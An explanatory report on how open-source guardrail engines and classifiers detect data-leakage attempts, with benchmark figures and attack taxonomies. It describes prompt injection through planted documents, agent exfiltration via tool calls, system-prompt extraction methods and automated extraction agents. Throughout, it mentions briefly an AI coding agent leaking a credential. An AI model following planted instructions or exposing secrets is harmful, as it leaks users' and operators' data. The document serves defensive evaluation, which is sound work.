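# Detecting data-leakage attempts with open-source AI guardrails

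## Guardrail engines, jailbreaks, injections and leaks

A guardrail engine is software that inspects what goes into or comes out of a language model and blocks, edits or flags it. Companies add these engines to chatbots and agents because a model's own training does not stop every bad request. Several of the best-known engines are open source. A common complaint is that these open-source engines catch jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden content out of a model) and prompt injections (attempts to take over its instructions) more often than attempts to extract data. No single study establishes this for open-source engines in general, and whether it is true of a particular deployment depends on where the engine is placed, what its developers built it to flag and which checks are turned on.

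### One request and its inspection points

For example, a furniture shop might have an assistant on its website. The assistant has a system prompt containing the shop's standing instructions, which the model receives before the customer's message. It also has a document store with return policies and old support tickets, and one tool, which looks up an order and e-mails a copy of the record to an address the model fills in. A customer asks whether she can still return a sofa that came late.

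1. Her message arrives. An input check can inspect it before anything else happens.
2. The application searches the document store and adds a few passages to the model's input. A retrieval check can drop a passage or mask parts of it. (An application that fetches documents like this is a retrieval system; the research literature mostly says retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.)
3. The model calls the tool. A check here can inspect the order number and e-mail address going out, and the record coming back.
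4. The model writes its reply. An output check can inspect the reply before the customer gets it.

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source engine, has a type of check, or "rail", for each of these points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input, retrieval, execution and output rails, plus dialog rails that steer a conversation over several turns. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA. In the version that Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* documents, the chat endpoint applies rails to the user's message and the model's response, and a developer can send retrieved text and tool payloads to a separate endpoint for checking. An operator who calls only the chat endpoint has probably left steps 2 and 3 unchecked.

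That gap matters because the model receives the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's message as one stream of text. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing at run time separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. An input check never receives the retrieved passages, and an output check runs too late to keep a bad one from reaching the model.

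Coverage also differs by type of check. NVIDIA's table of uses lists jailbreak protection for input only, and personal-data detection for input, retrieval and output but not tool calls. So if the shop's model puts a home address into a tool call, the standard personal-data check does not cover it, though operators can write custom rails for all five stages.

### What the attacker wants

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its safety training or rules forbid. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. A leakage attempt is an input meant to make a system disclose data the recipient is not entitled to, such as another customer's address, an internal price list or the system prompt. How the system discloses the data matters little to the attacker.

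The definitions overlap because control is often useful for getting something else. Ahmed and colleagues deal with this by recording the route of an attack separately from its goal. The route is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the chat, and indirect if the attacker plants them in a document that the application later retrieves. The goal is one of three: overriding the operator's instructions, extracting data, or producing output that policy would block. Ahmed and colleagues count an extraction as successful when the response contains verbatim or near-verbatim pieces of the system prompt or of private material in the model's input. (They call this "data exfiltration". Below, exfiltration has a narrower sense: sending data out of a system through a channel such as a tool call or a web request.)

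In the furniture shop, an attacker could file a support ticket with instructions hidden in it, which the document store then indexes. Weeks later a customer asks about her sofa, the application retrieves the ticket, and the model follows the instructions and e-mails her order record to the attacker. The attacker has used an injection to cause a leak. The input check examined only the customer's question, which was harmless.

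A leak can also happen without an injection. For example, a user might enter someone else's order number and politely ask for the delivery address. The request contains no forbidden topic and no attempt to override anything.

Labels in the field do not follow these distinctions consistently. The first version of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for prompt attacks, had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *Prompt Guard 86M*, illustrates the jailbreak label with a prompt that tells the model to drop its instructions and show its system prompt, which is a leakage attempt if classified by the attacker's goal. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) treats attempts to extract the system prompt as one of six families of injection. A published detection rate for "injections" or "jailbreaks" may therefore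 cover some leakage attempts, and finding out how many requires checking the test data.

### Engines and the models they call

A guardrail engine runs checks and acts on the results. A guardrail model is a trained classifier that an engine calls to score a text. LLM Guard, NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI, Vigil and Rebuff are engines. Llama Guard, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard are guardrail models. The difference matters to a buyer because a check that relies on a model covers only what that model can detect, and that range can be narrow.

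Prompt Guard 2, for example, labels a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work (Meta, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*). The polite request for a stranger's address does not meet that definition. Meta also dropped the old injection label, which covered text that might cause a model to follow stray instructions, because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 takes 512 tokens at a time (a few hundred words), so developers have to split long documents. It is designed to screen prompts, not responses, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*.

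PIGuard is also a classifier for prompt injections. LLM Guard includes another, which works only in English, does not detect jailbreaks and produces false positives on system prompts, according to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*.

According to Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*, version 3 of the model classifies both prompts and responses against fourteen hazard categories drawn up by the industry consortium MLCommons, and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories violated. The categories include privacy but not disclosure of a system prompt. IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are also general safety classifiers, and Qwen3Guard has a category for personal information. Such a category can catch a home address in a reply, but the classifier cannot determine whether the person asking lives there.

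The engines come closer to a leakage check, and their defaults matter a good deal. Protect AI's *LLM Guard* advertises that it prevents data leakage and resists injection. The toolkit has 15 input scanners and 20 output scanners, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, and the developer chooses which to run. One input scanner replaces names, numbers and other personal details with placeholders, and another looks for passwords and API keys. The output scanner in Protect AI's *Sensitive Scanner* looks for the types of personal data that the developer names, and can redact them. A team that turns on only the injection scanner has no leakage check.

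NeMo Guardrails detects personal data with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool that finds personal details using patterns and trained models. According to NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration*, the check runs only after the operator installs Presidio and a language model for it, lists the types of data to look for, and adds the check separately to each input, retrieval or output rail that needs it. The operator also chooses whether to detect or mask the data. On user input, detection makes the bot refuse, while masking hides the sensitive parts and lets the request continue. NeMo also has "self-check" rails, which prompt a language model to decide whether a text breaks a rule (an LLM judge). Operators can add a rule about leakage to that prompt, but NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* warns that the example prompts are only a starting point.

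Guardrails AI works through validators, small checks that a developer installs one by one. Its personal-data validator, which is installed separately, combines Presidio with a recogniser based on GLiNER, a model for finding named entities. OpenAI's guardrails library similarly requires the operator to name the types of personal data to check for, and by default it masks the data without blocking.

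Two smaller projects, Rebuff and Vigil, target prompt injection, and Protect AI describes Rebuff that way. Both also offer one check specific to leaks, in which a developer puts a canary (a unique marker string) in the system prompt and then searches the model's responses for it. This check also has to be set up deliberately.

None of the five engines checks for leaks by default. The ready-made check in the three larger ones mostly searches for personal data, so it can miss a leaked system prompt or price list that contains none.

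### Which projects are still alive

LLM Guard is no longer maintained. Its repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben in *LLM Guard Is Archived*. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a replacement, but Cankurt relays the same news from Protect AI itself, which has also stopped maintaining the project's models. The last release, 0.3.16, dates from May 2025. The danger is that the package still installs without trouble, although its API key patterns and injection classifier will no longer keep up with new formats and attacks. A fork with newer features is available from PyPI, the Python package index, but it is worth checking who maintains it before using it.

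NeMo Guardrails is in active development. pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails*, a page of download statistics, dates version 0.25.0 to 19 November 2026. Running a recent version matters more than usual here because version 0.24.0 fixed checks that passed text when they should have reported an error, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. In one case, the engine treated a check as successful when it could not parse a content-safety model's answer. In another, the endpoint for checks returned a pass when the requested rails could not run on the messages supplied. More than half of the downloads pepy.tech counted over the last quarter, including automated builds, were of versions older than 0.24.0.

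Guardrails AI is also still maintained, and Snyk's *guardrails-ai* rated its maintenance as healthy in mid-2026. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, to PyPI, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-45758*. With version 0.11.0, Guardrails AI then moved its validators to ordinary PyPI packages and set 6 August 2026 as the cutoff for its old registry and hosted inference. Older setup guides, including one for the personal-data validator, use the retired installation command. Rebuff and Vigil both date from 2023, so a prospective user should first check the date of the last commit.

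### Recall, false positives, precision and thresholds

Four terms come up in every evaluation of a guardrail.

- Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of attacks that a detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks.
- The decision threshold is the score above which the engine treats a text as an attack. Lowering it can only raise recall and the false positive rate, or leave them where they are.

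Maiorano tested defences for a programming tutor by running 369 injections and 111 harmless student queries through his own pipeline of filters, through Prompt Guard and through NeMo Guardrails. He set the thresholds for outside classifiers on separate data. He gives the counts for his own pipeline; the other counts below are calculated from his percentages.

| Defence | Injections flagged (of 369) | Harmless queries flagged (of 111) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
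|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's pipeline | 198 | 0 | 53.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 227 | 4 | 61.5% | 3.6% | 98.3% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 369 | 18 | 100% | 16.2% | 95.3% |

NeMo Guardrails caught every attack but also blocked about one in six harmless queries, which recall alone does not measure. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports protection rates of up to 100% for a sample bot but acknowledges that the experiment did not examine whether the rails also block legitimate requests.

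The precision column is higher than a shop would see in practice, because 77% of the test queries were attacks. Suppose the furniture shop gets 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. At the rates in the table, NeMo Guardrails would flag all 100 attacks and 16,200 harmless requests, for a precision of about 0.6%. Prompt Guard would flag about 62 attacks and 3,600 harmless requests, for a precision of 1.7%. Maiorano's pipeline wrongly flagged none of the 111 harmless queries, but its true error rate may be above zero. A filter that wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless queries would get the same result about 6% of the time. Maiorano also generated the queries with a language model's help, for one tutoring product, so a shop should expect different rates.

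A classifier can have a high AUC, a common summary score, and still miss most attacks when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On Meta's private benchmark of English prompts, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of the attacks with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model has an only slightly higher AUC of 0.998, but Meta reports that it catches 97.5% at the same false positive rate. Personal-data checks also have thresholds. The default for Presidio in NeMo Guardrails is 0.2, low enough to flag text on weak evidence, and NVIDIA's sample configuration raises it to 0.6.

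Figures that developers report for their own models need the same reading. Protect AI reports that its injection classifier achieved 99.74% recall, 91.59% precision and 95.25% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training data. Together, these figures imply that it flagged roughly 9% of the harmless prompts, which the model card does not report. When Meta tested a Protect AI classifier on AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, it prevented 22.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%; the larger version of Meta's own Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2%. Meta was testing a competitor's product, and preventing attacks in an agent is a different measure from flagging prompts in a dataset. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the 99.74% recall would have badly overestimated the protection to expect in an agent.

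## The kinds of leakage attempt and where each can be seen

A detection rate for leakage depends on which attempts the tester included, because the attempts differ widely. A request for a chatbot's instructions can look suspicious before the model answers, but a request for a delivery address looks suspicious only to someone who knows the address belongs to another customer. The table sorts attempts by where the data is. Its last row covers the reverse case, in which a user gives confidential data to an outside model.

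| Where the data lies | Who attempts it | What the request looks like | Where the sign appears | What the defender must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Competitors, curious users, attackers preparing a second attack | A request to show, repeat or complete the instructions, sometimes spread over several messages | The prompt, if the request is open; the response, if the model complies | The text of the system prompt and the earlier messages |
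| Secret or credential in the model's input | Anyone who wants access to another system | A request for the secret or for text that contains it | The response or a tool call | The secret itself, or at least its format |
| Documents in a retrieval system | Outsiders who find an open chatbot; staff without clearance | An ordinary question about a restricted subject | The retrieved passages and the response | Who may read each document |
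| Another user's records or session | Fraudsters, stalkers, other customers | An ordinary lookup with someone else's name or number | The tool call and the response | Who is asking and which records are theirs |
| Training data the model has memorised | Researchers, rights holders, people hunting for keys or personal details | The start of a text to continue, or a gap to fill | The response | The original text, or a format to search for |
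| Data an agent can reach and send out | Someone who plants instructions in a document, e-mail or web page | Often no request from the user at all | The tool call | The user's task and the destinations it requires |
| Confidential data a user pastes into an outside model | Employees, usually without ill intent | An ordinary task with confidential text attached | The outgoing prompt | Which data may leave and who will receive it |

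One attack can belong in several rows. For example, a system prompt may contain a password, and an agent may send out a document it retrieved.

### System prompts and the secrets in them

Operators put business logic, safety rules and tool instructions in the system prompt. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) write that an attacker who obtains it learns how the application works and can target later attacks better. They divide single-message attempts into explicit ones, which ask outright for the prompt or the rules, and implicit ones, which try to make the model repeat or complete text that contains them. A check on the incoming prompt has a fair chance of catching both kinds.

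A filter that scores messages one at a time is less likely to catch an attempt spread over a conversation. Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's assistant which guidelines it follows, and a few messages later asks for their exact wording. Each message could come from an honest customer who wants a clear answer. The evidence is in the combination, which the filter never scores. Many attackers, however, succeed with a single direct request.

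The response is easier to check, because the operator wrote the system prompt and can compare it with the model's output. Nayan and colleagues count output as a leak if it reproduces the prompt verbatim, nearly verbatim or with equivalent meaning. Comparing strings finds the first two well enough, but it can miss a paraphrase.

A password or API key is a smaller target. A developer may have put it in the system prompt, and *Internal Information Exposure*, from the language-model testing company Giskard, traces the risk of prompt leakage to that habit. Many keys have a recognisable format, so an output scanner can search for them without knowing their values. A code word has no such format, so the defender must give the scanner the word itself. The scanner does not need to check who is asking, because a chatbot has no good reason to show anyone a live key.

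### Documents and other people's records

Attackers can look for a company's documents with plain questions. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes unknown groups that asked a trivial question about the number of US states some 27,000 times to find models that answer without a login. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, gave IT Brew a hypothetical example in which an attacker who finds such a model then asks for the company's drawings of a particular airplane. Such a request is hard to detect because an engineer at the company might type the same words.

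Such a request cannot be identified as a leakage attempt from its text alone. The defender needs a record of who may read the drawings and a check that compares the requester's identity with that record. This check can first run at retrieval, before the drawings reach the model.

Operators also sometimes forget that users can access uploaded files. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* cites an analysis in which researchers probed custom versions of ChatGPT and extracted from some of them both their instructions and the documents their makers had uploaded.

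A request for another customer's record poses a similar problem because the evidence is in two places. In the furniture shop, the tool call contains an order number and the login session identifies the customer, so detecting the leak requires checking whether the order belongs to that customer. A personal-data recogniser such as Presidio cannot make that check, and masking every address would prevent the shop from telling customers their own delivery addresses.

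Some attackers can get data without prompting the model. In The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the security company Intruder reports that it sampled about a million exposed services and found that many had no authentication, often because the software ships with it turned off. One chatbot exposed a user's full conversation history. Intruder also found more than 90 open installations of tools for building agents, in sectors including government, marketing and finance, where a visitor could read the prompts and change the workflows. Intruder sells security services, and its account is the only evidence here on exposed sessions, but the mechanism is simple and plausible. A guardrail engine doesn't help against it because the visitor reads the stored conversation directly.

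### Memorised training data

A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. The attacker typically supplies part of a text and asks the model to complete it, so the request may look like a writing exercise.

Training data can contain secrets. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* reports that Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found roughly 12,000 live keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a large web archive used to train language models. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. The repetition matters because models memorise repeated text more readily. However, the count covers only what was in the archive and does not establish that any model will reproduce a particular key.

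The operator of an application rarely has a copy of the model's training data. An output check can look for text that resembles keys or personal details, or compare a response with texts the operator holds, but it cannot recognise a memorised private letter that the operator does not have.

### Agents

When a model can act, the attacker may not have to talk to it. Operant AI (2025) describes an attack that it calls Shadow Escape on assistants connected to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. It has three steps:

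1. The attacker hides instructions in a document that looks legitimate, and someone uploads it to the assistant.
2. The assistant searches the connected databases and brings up sensitive records that the user did not ask for.
3. The hidden instructions make the assistant send the records to an outside address as what looks like a routine analytics upload.

Operant AI sells protection against such attacks, so its claim that this one affects every agent that uses MCP needs independent confirmation. The sequence is plausible, and the furniture shop's poisoned support ticket works in much the same way. The user's prompt shows no sign of the attack and the reply may not either, so the attack may be visible only in the document and the tool call. To recognise the upload as theft, the defender must know which addresses the agent has a legitimate reason to contact and whether the user's task called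 for those records.

This also widens what a defender has to list as sensitive. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports a rule from Rich Harang of NVIDIA: "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it." By that rule, the list should cover everything the agent can read, including the many records its usual tasks don't use.

### Confidential data pasted into an outside model

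In the reverse case, an employee leaks data while asking a chatbot for help with a task. Samsung employees, for example, gave away sensitive semiconductor source files when they used ChatGPT to debug code, according to SC Media. The leaked data is in the outgoing prompt, so the company can scan the prompt before it is sent. It can search for keys and personal details by their format. Source code and contracts are harder to detect because the filter has to distinguish the company's own from everyone else's.

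A company can see very little of what happens to text after it has been sent. Hussein and Samy (2026), of the security consultancy IOActive, point out that organisations cannot reliably tell whether a cloud AI provider later analyses code that has left their control. Even if the provider never trains on the text, copies may exist in temporary logs or in records for debugging and abuse monitoring, according to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*. Some providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing.

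Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested what happens to prompts after they are sent. Between July and November 2026, its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique secret as bait, such as a web address or a working but worthless key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, Moore put each secret in one request to one provider, and sent otherwise identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If anyone later used a secret, he knew which route had leaked it. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that Moore traced about 2,000 routes.

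The most serious finding was that intruders had apparently compromised at least three companies that host models. They took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's service. According to UA.News, the intruders also looked for stored files and more secrets, and tried to add their own accounts to keep their access. The hosting provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore infers that someone was copying data where it entered the provider's infrastructure.

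Resellers were a separate weakness. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several in one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using standard logging features, without breaking into anything. McDaniel adds that one router, a service that passes a request on to one of many companies offering the same model, was forwarding traffic to a marketplace it did not disclose.

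Moore also recorded visits to the bait web addresses from a Chinese AI laboratory's systems. The visits followed more than half of the requests sent to the laboratory's models from July through October, and about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention. A visit to a link is weaker evidence than the use of a stolen key, because automated systems open links for many reasons. But Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) reports that someone opened links days after the requests, in one case 24 days later, despite the retention setting, which means that someone must have kept at least the link.

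If Moore's tracing is right, the experiment shows that a retention setting did not reliably control what happened further along the route. It does not establish how common such leaks are. Techno-Science notes that it does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations, and the two-thirds figure concerns one laboratory.

OpenRouter, the router that carried the test prompts, removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. It says nobody breached its own systems. Accounts differ on which providers it removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, citing OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter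 nor Dragos named the removed providers, and that the report it follows does not link the three companies' own disclosures to the removals.

ENTER.CO relays disclosures from three companies. Together AI reported that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts. Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server. Novita had misconfigured its routing and sent some requests to the model developer's own service for more than five months.

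None of these failures involved a prompt that asked a model to reveal anything, so a filter for attacks would not have flagged them. The operator can instead remove secrets before the text leaves, using LLM Guard's input scanners or NeMo Guardrails' masking. McDaniel recommends the same, though his employer, GitGuardian, sells a product for it. Network Security Magazine cautions that a filter for known key formats will miss sensitive data that does not look like a key. Masking also has to come before any check that uses a hosted language model as a judge, because that check sends the text to an outside provider.

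### The two OWASP entries

Vendors often describe their coverage using a ranked list of risks for language-model applications, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Two entries in the 2025 edition deal with leaks.

- LLM02:2025 is sensitive information disclosure. It covers personal data, proprietary algorithms and source code, and confidential business data, according to SC Media.
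- LLM07:2025 is system prompt leakage, the exposure of the internal instructions or configuration that guide a model. Giskard gives API keys and application rules as examples of what these may contain.

The first row of the table falls under LLM07, but a password inside a system prompt falls under both LLM07 and LLM02. The remaining rows are mostly LLM02. This includes the reverse case, since SC Media treats the Samsung incident as an example of LLM02. An agent taken over by a planted document also involves LLM01, prompt injection.

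LLM02 thus covers leaks that appear in the outgoing prompt, the response or a tool call, and some that a check can recognise only with a list of permissions. A vendor could claim to address LLM02 with just one scanner for personal data, so a buyer should ask which rows of the table the product handles.

### What the published probes test

A leakage probe is a leakage attempt written as a test case. The best-known collections cover the table unevenly.

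garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, has a group of probes called leakreplay, which test for memorised training data. They use texts from the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, literature and the Harry Potter books. Some probes hide a name in a passage and have the model fill it in. Others supply the start of an excerpt, and garak compares the beginning of the response with the known continuation.

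These designs can give very different results. In tests published by AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 failed 180 of 256 fill-in items from literature by supplying the hidden word, but passed all 30 completion items from the *New York Times*. The tests used different texts as well as different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone. Still, a model may be able to fill in names from a famous novel because reviews and summaries mention them, even if it can't reproduce a page of the book. A fill-in failure is therefore rather weak evidence that the model would disclose a private document.

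The name "leakreplay" can also mislead a buyer. NVIDIA reports full protection on this group for a sample bot with all its rails on, but the result concerns published books and articles, and the scan has no separate category for extracting the system prompt. The OWASP labels can mislead too, because garak tags leakreplay with LLM06 and LLM10, which are numbers from an older edition of the list. LLM06 used to mean sensitive information disclosure, but in the 2025 edition it means excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act.

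For system prompts, garak has another probe, which combines prompts from public datasets with attack templates such as direct requests, role-play and encoding tricks. garak then breaks the system prompt into short overlapping sequences of characters, called n-grams, and computes

score = (n-grams of the system prompt that appear in the response) ÷ (all n-grams of the system prompt).

An exact copy of the system prompt scores 1.0, a copy with small differences in wording about 0.85, and a response with some shared phrases about 0.5. The score measures how much of the prompt leaked, which can differ a lot from how much damage the leak did. If a long reply includes one 20-character key from a 2,000-character system prompt, the key adds only about 0.01 to the score.

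Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game, comes closer to the theft of a single secret. In the game, a defender instructs a model to say "access granted" only to someone who enters a secret code, and an attacker tries to defeat the instruction. Half of the collection covers hijacking, where the attacker gets the model to grant access without the code, and the other half covers extraction, where the attacker gets it to reveal the code.

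A result "on Tensor Trust" may therefore have nothing to do with leakage. LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails* (2025) tested a range of open and commercial guardrails with only the hijacking half, yet lists LLM02 and LLM07 among the OWASP entries related to its assessment. It used Guardrails AI's jailbreak detector and LLM Guard's injection scanner, so it did not test either engine's check for personal data. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, also uses 250 Tensor Trust prompts to test defences against injection. Readers need to know which half the prompts came from before they can count such a result as evidence about leakage.

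Research on extracting system prompts has become increasingly automated. Nayan and colleagues trace it from Perez and Ribeiro, who studied prompt leaking as one goal of injection, to Zhang and colleagues, who systematically measured whether a model's outputs recover the protected prompt. Raccoon, a benchmark, sorts extraction strategies into 14 categories. PLeak searches for queries automatically instead of using handwritten ones. It develops them on stand-in models, first to recover the opening words of a system prompt and then to recover more and more of it, and relies on the queries also working on the real target. LeakAgent uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train an attacking model to extract system prompts and other private data.

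*Just Ask* (2026) describes an agent that finds extraction strategies on its own, with no handwritten prompts and only an ordinary user's access. At each step, it scores strategies by their record so far, adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and picks the one with the highest score. This rule, known as Upper Confidence Bound, keeps the agent from settling too early on one approach. A fixed list of known requests poorly represents such an attacker because the attacker adapts each request to the previous reply.

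PromptFuzz also generates attacks automatically by altering existing ones, but it tests prompt injection. Nayan and colleagues state that it is not designed to reconstruct system prompts, and that success at injection or jailbreaking does not establish success at extraction. Similarly, a guardrail's good results against PromptFuzz are not evidence that it detects PLeak or the attacks of Zhang and colleagues.

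PLeak, *Just Ask* and Raccoon concern LLM07, and leakreplay belongs under LLM02. Tensor Trust's extraction attacks fit both OWASP entries, because the access code they target is a secret inside the operator's instructions. LeakAgent covers parts of both. None of these collections tests whether one furniture-shop customer can obtain another's order, or whether a sales assistant can read the board's minutes. This would be hard to test with a ready-made set, because the right answer depends on the shop's own records and who is allowed to see them.

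## What the measurements show about leakage detection

Published measurements do not show that open-source guardrails generally detect leakage attempts less often than other attacks. Checks that look for attempts to override instructions miss many plain requests for a system prompt, but in one study a trained classifier caught nearly all such requests. In another study, five of seven setups caught attempts to steal a secret more often than attempts to take over a model.

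In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) ran LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff on attempts to extract a system prompt. Delaunay compared the extraction and hijacking attacks from Tensor Trust, but used general decision models rather than guardrail engines. Maiorano's attacks on a programming tutor include a family that targets the system prompt. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 guardrails and general language models on jailbreaks, injections and harmful content, with privacy as one of the harm categories. None of these four studies reports a single open-source engine's recall separately for jailbreaks, injections and leakage attempts, which a direct test of the claim would need.

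The table shows their results. The comparison column shows the same system's recall on other attacks in the same study or, where marked "all", on all attacks combined.

| Data sought | System | Study | Inspection point | Recall | Comparison | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | LLM Guard, injection scanner | Gakh and Bahsi | Prompt | 99.9% | None | 12.7% |
| System prompt | Rebuff, with repairs | Gakh and Bahsi | Prompt and response | 98.1% | None | 3.4% |
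| System prompt | Vigil | Gakh and Bahsi | Prompt and response | 83.8% | None | 0.0% |
| System prompt | NeMo Guardrails, default | Maiorano | Prompt | 100% | 100% (all) | 16.2% |
| System prompt | Own pipeline, English | Maiorano | Prompt | 47.1% | 74.9% (all) | 0.0% |
| System prompt | Own pipeline, Portuguese | Maiorano | Prompt | 0.0% | 26.5% (all) | 0.0% |
| Access code | Clef-27B | Delaunay | Prompt | 98.5% | 91.7% (hijacking) | 0.0% |
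| Access code | Clef-Flash-9B | Delaunay | Prompt | 83.1% | 76.7% (hijacking) | 0.0% |
| Access code | Nimble-9B | Delaunay | Prompt | 81.5% | 56.7% (hijacking) | 0.0% |
| Access code | Tev1-4B | Delaunay | Prompt | 80.0% | 60.0% (hijacking) | 0.0% |
| Access code | Tev1-0.8B | Delaunay | Prompt | 13.8% | 5.0% (hijacking) | 0.8% |
| Access code | Gemma4-8B, first token | Delaunay | Prompt | 58.5% | 68.3% (hijacking) | 0.0% |
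| Access code | Gemma4-8B, JSON | Delaunay | Prompt | 55.4% | 66.7% (hijacking) | 0.0% |
| Private facts about a third person | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Waibl and colleagues | Prompt | 93.0% | 94.9% (all) | 0.0% |
| Private facts about a third person | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Waibl and colleagues | Response | 99.0% | 95.8% (all) | 0.0% |
| Private facts about a third person | Granite Guardian 3.3 | Waibl and colleagues | Prompt | 93.0% | 93.1% (all) | 0.3% |
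| Private facts about a third person | Llama Guard 4 | Waibl and colleagues | Prompt | 69.0% | 70.4% (all) | 2.0% |

### Three open-source engines and 11,000 prompt leaks

Gakh and Bahsi built an assistant that answers questions about stored documents, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and wrote prompts to make it disclose its system prompt. They used five techniques: asking plainly, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, padding the message with repeated characters, asking for a reply that opens with agreement, and disguising the spelling. These techniques and combinations of them formed 11 attack classes. For each class, they kept 1,000 prompts that had worked on the assistant. They added 1,000 harmless prompts to the set.

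The test of LLM Guard covered only its injection scanner, in version 0.3.15, the project's second-to-last release. The scanner passes each prompt to Protect AI's classifier. Vigil can call the same classifier. It also applies pattern rules, searches a database of known attacks for similar prompts, uses a canary token, and compares the prompt with the response. Rebuff combines word matching, a database search, an LLM judge and a canary token.

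LLM Guard missed about 11 of the 11,000 attacks, but it flagged 127 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. Vigil flagged no harmless prompts and missed about one attack in six.

The Vigil and Rebuff figures are probably optimistic. Gakh and Bahsi tuned several thresholds on the same prompts that they used to measure the results. To do so, they maximised a score that combines precision and recall:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall), with β = 1/11.

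A β this small makes precision count for far more than recall. Vigil scores 0.998 despite missing about 1,780 attacks, while LLM Guard scores 0.989. This weighting is reasonable for a buyer who cannot tolerate false alarms, but one who is mainly worried about leaks would rank the engines differently. The preset thresholds are also likely to produce more false alarms, because the database searches in both Vigil and Rebuff flagged many harmless prompts at those settings.

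The Rebuff figures also apply to a version of the software with two repairs, and the released version would do worse. One repair changes how Rebuff handles canaries, and the other makes it treat an unreadable answer from the judge as a sign of attack.

Vigil's lower recall comes mostly from its rule for combining checks. At a threshold of 0.98, its classifier alone caught 98.6% of the attacks and flagged 5.0% of the harmless prompts. But under the rule that Gakh and Bahsi applied, a classifier hit counts only if the database search also flags the prompt, while a hit from the pattern rules or the canary is enough by itself. The database search misses attacks that do not resemble the stored ones. Gakh and Bahsi then tried their own combination of parts from Vigil and Rebuff, which flags a prompt if the pattern rules, the database search or the repaired canary flags it, or if both the classifier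 and the judge do. This caught 98.1% of attacks with 1.6% false positives, a better balance than either engine achieved.

#### Plain requests and override wording

Vigil's pattern rules caught 24.8% of the leakage attempts, and Rebuff's word matching caught 33%. Both checks look for wording that tells the model to disregard its instructions, and they missed most requests that lacked it.

The database searches had a milder form of the same problem. Gakh and Bahsi filled both databases with known override and role-play attacks. Vigil's search caught every leakage attempt that only added an override, but only 85.9% of those that just asked for the system prompt. Rebuff's search caught 100% and 91.4%, respectively. Disguising or padding the prompts lowered recall further, though adding examples of disguised prompts to Rebuff's database largely fixed the problem for those prompts.

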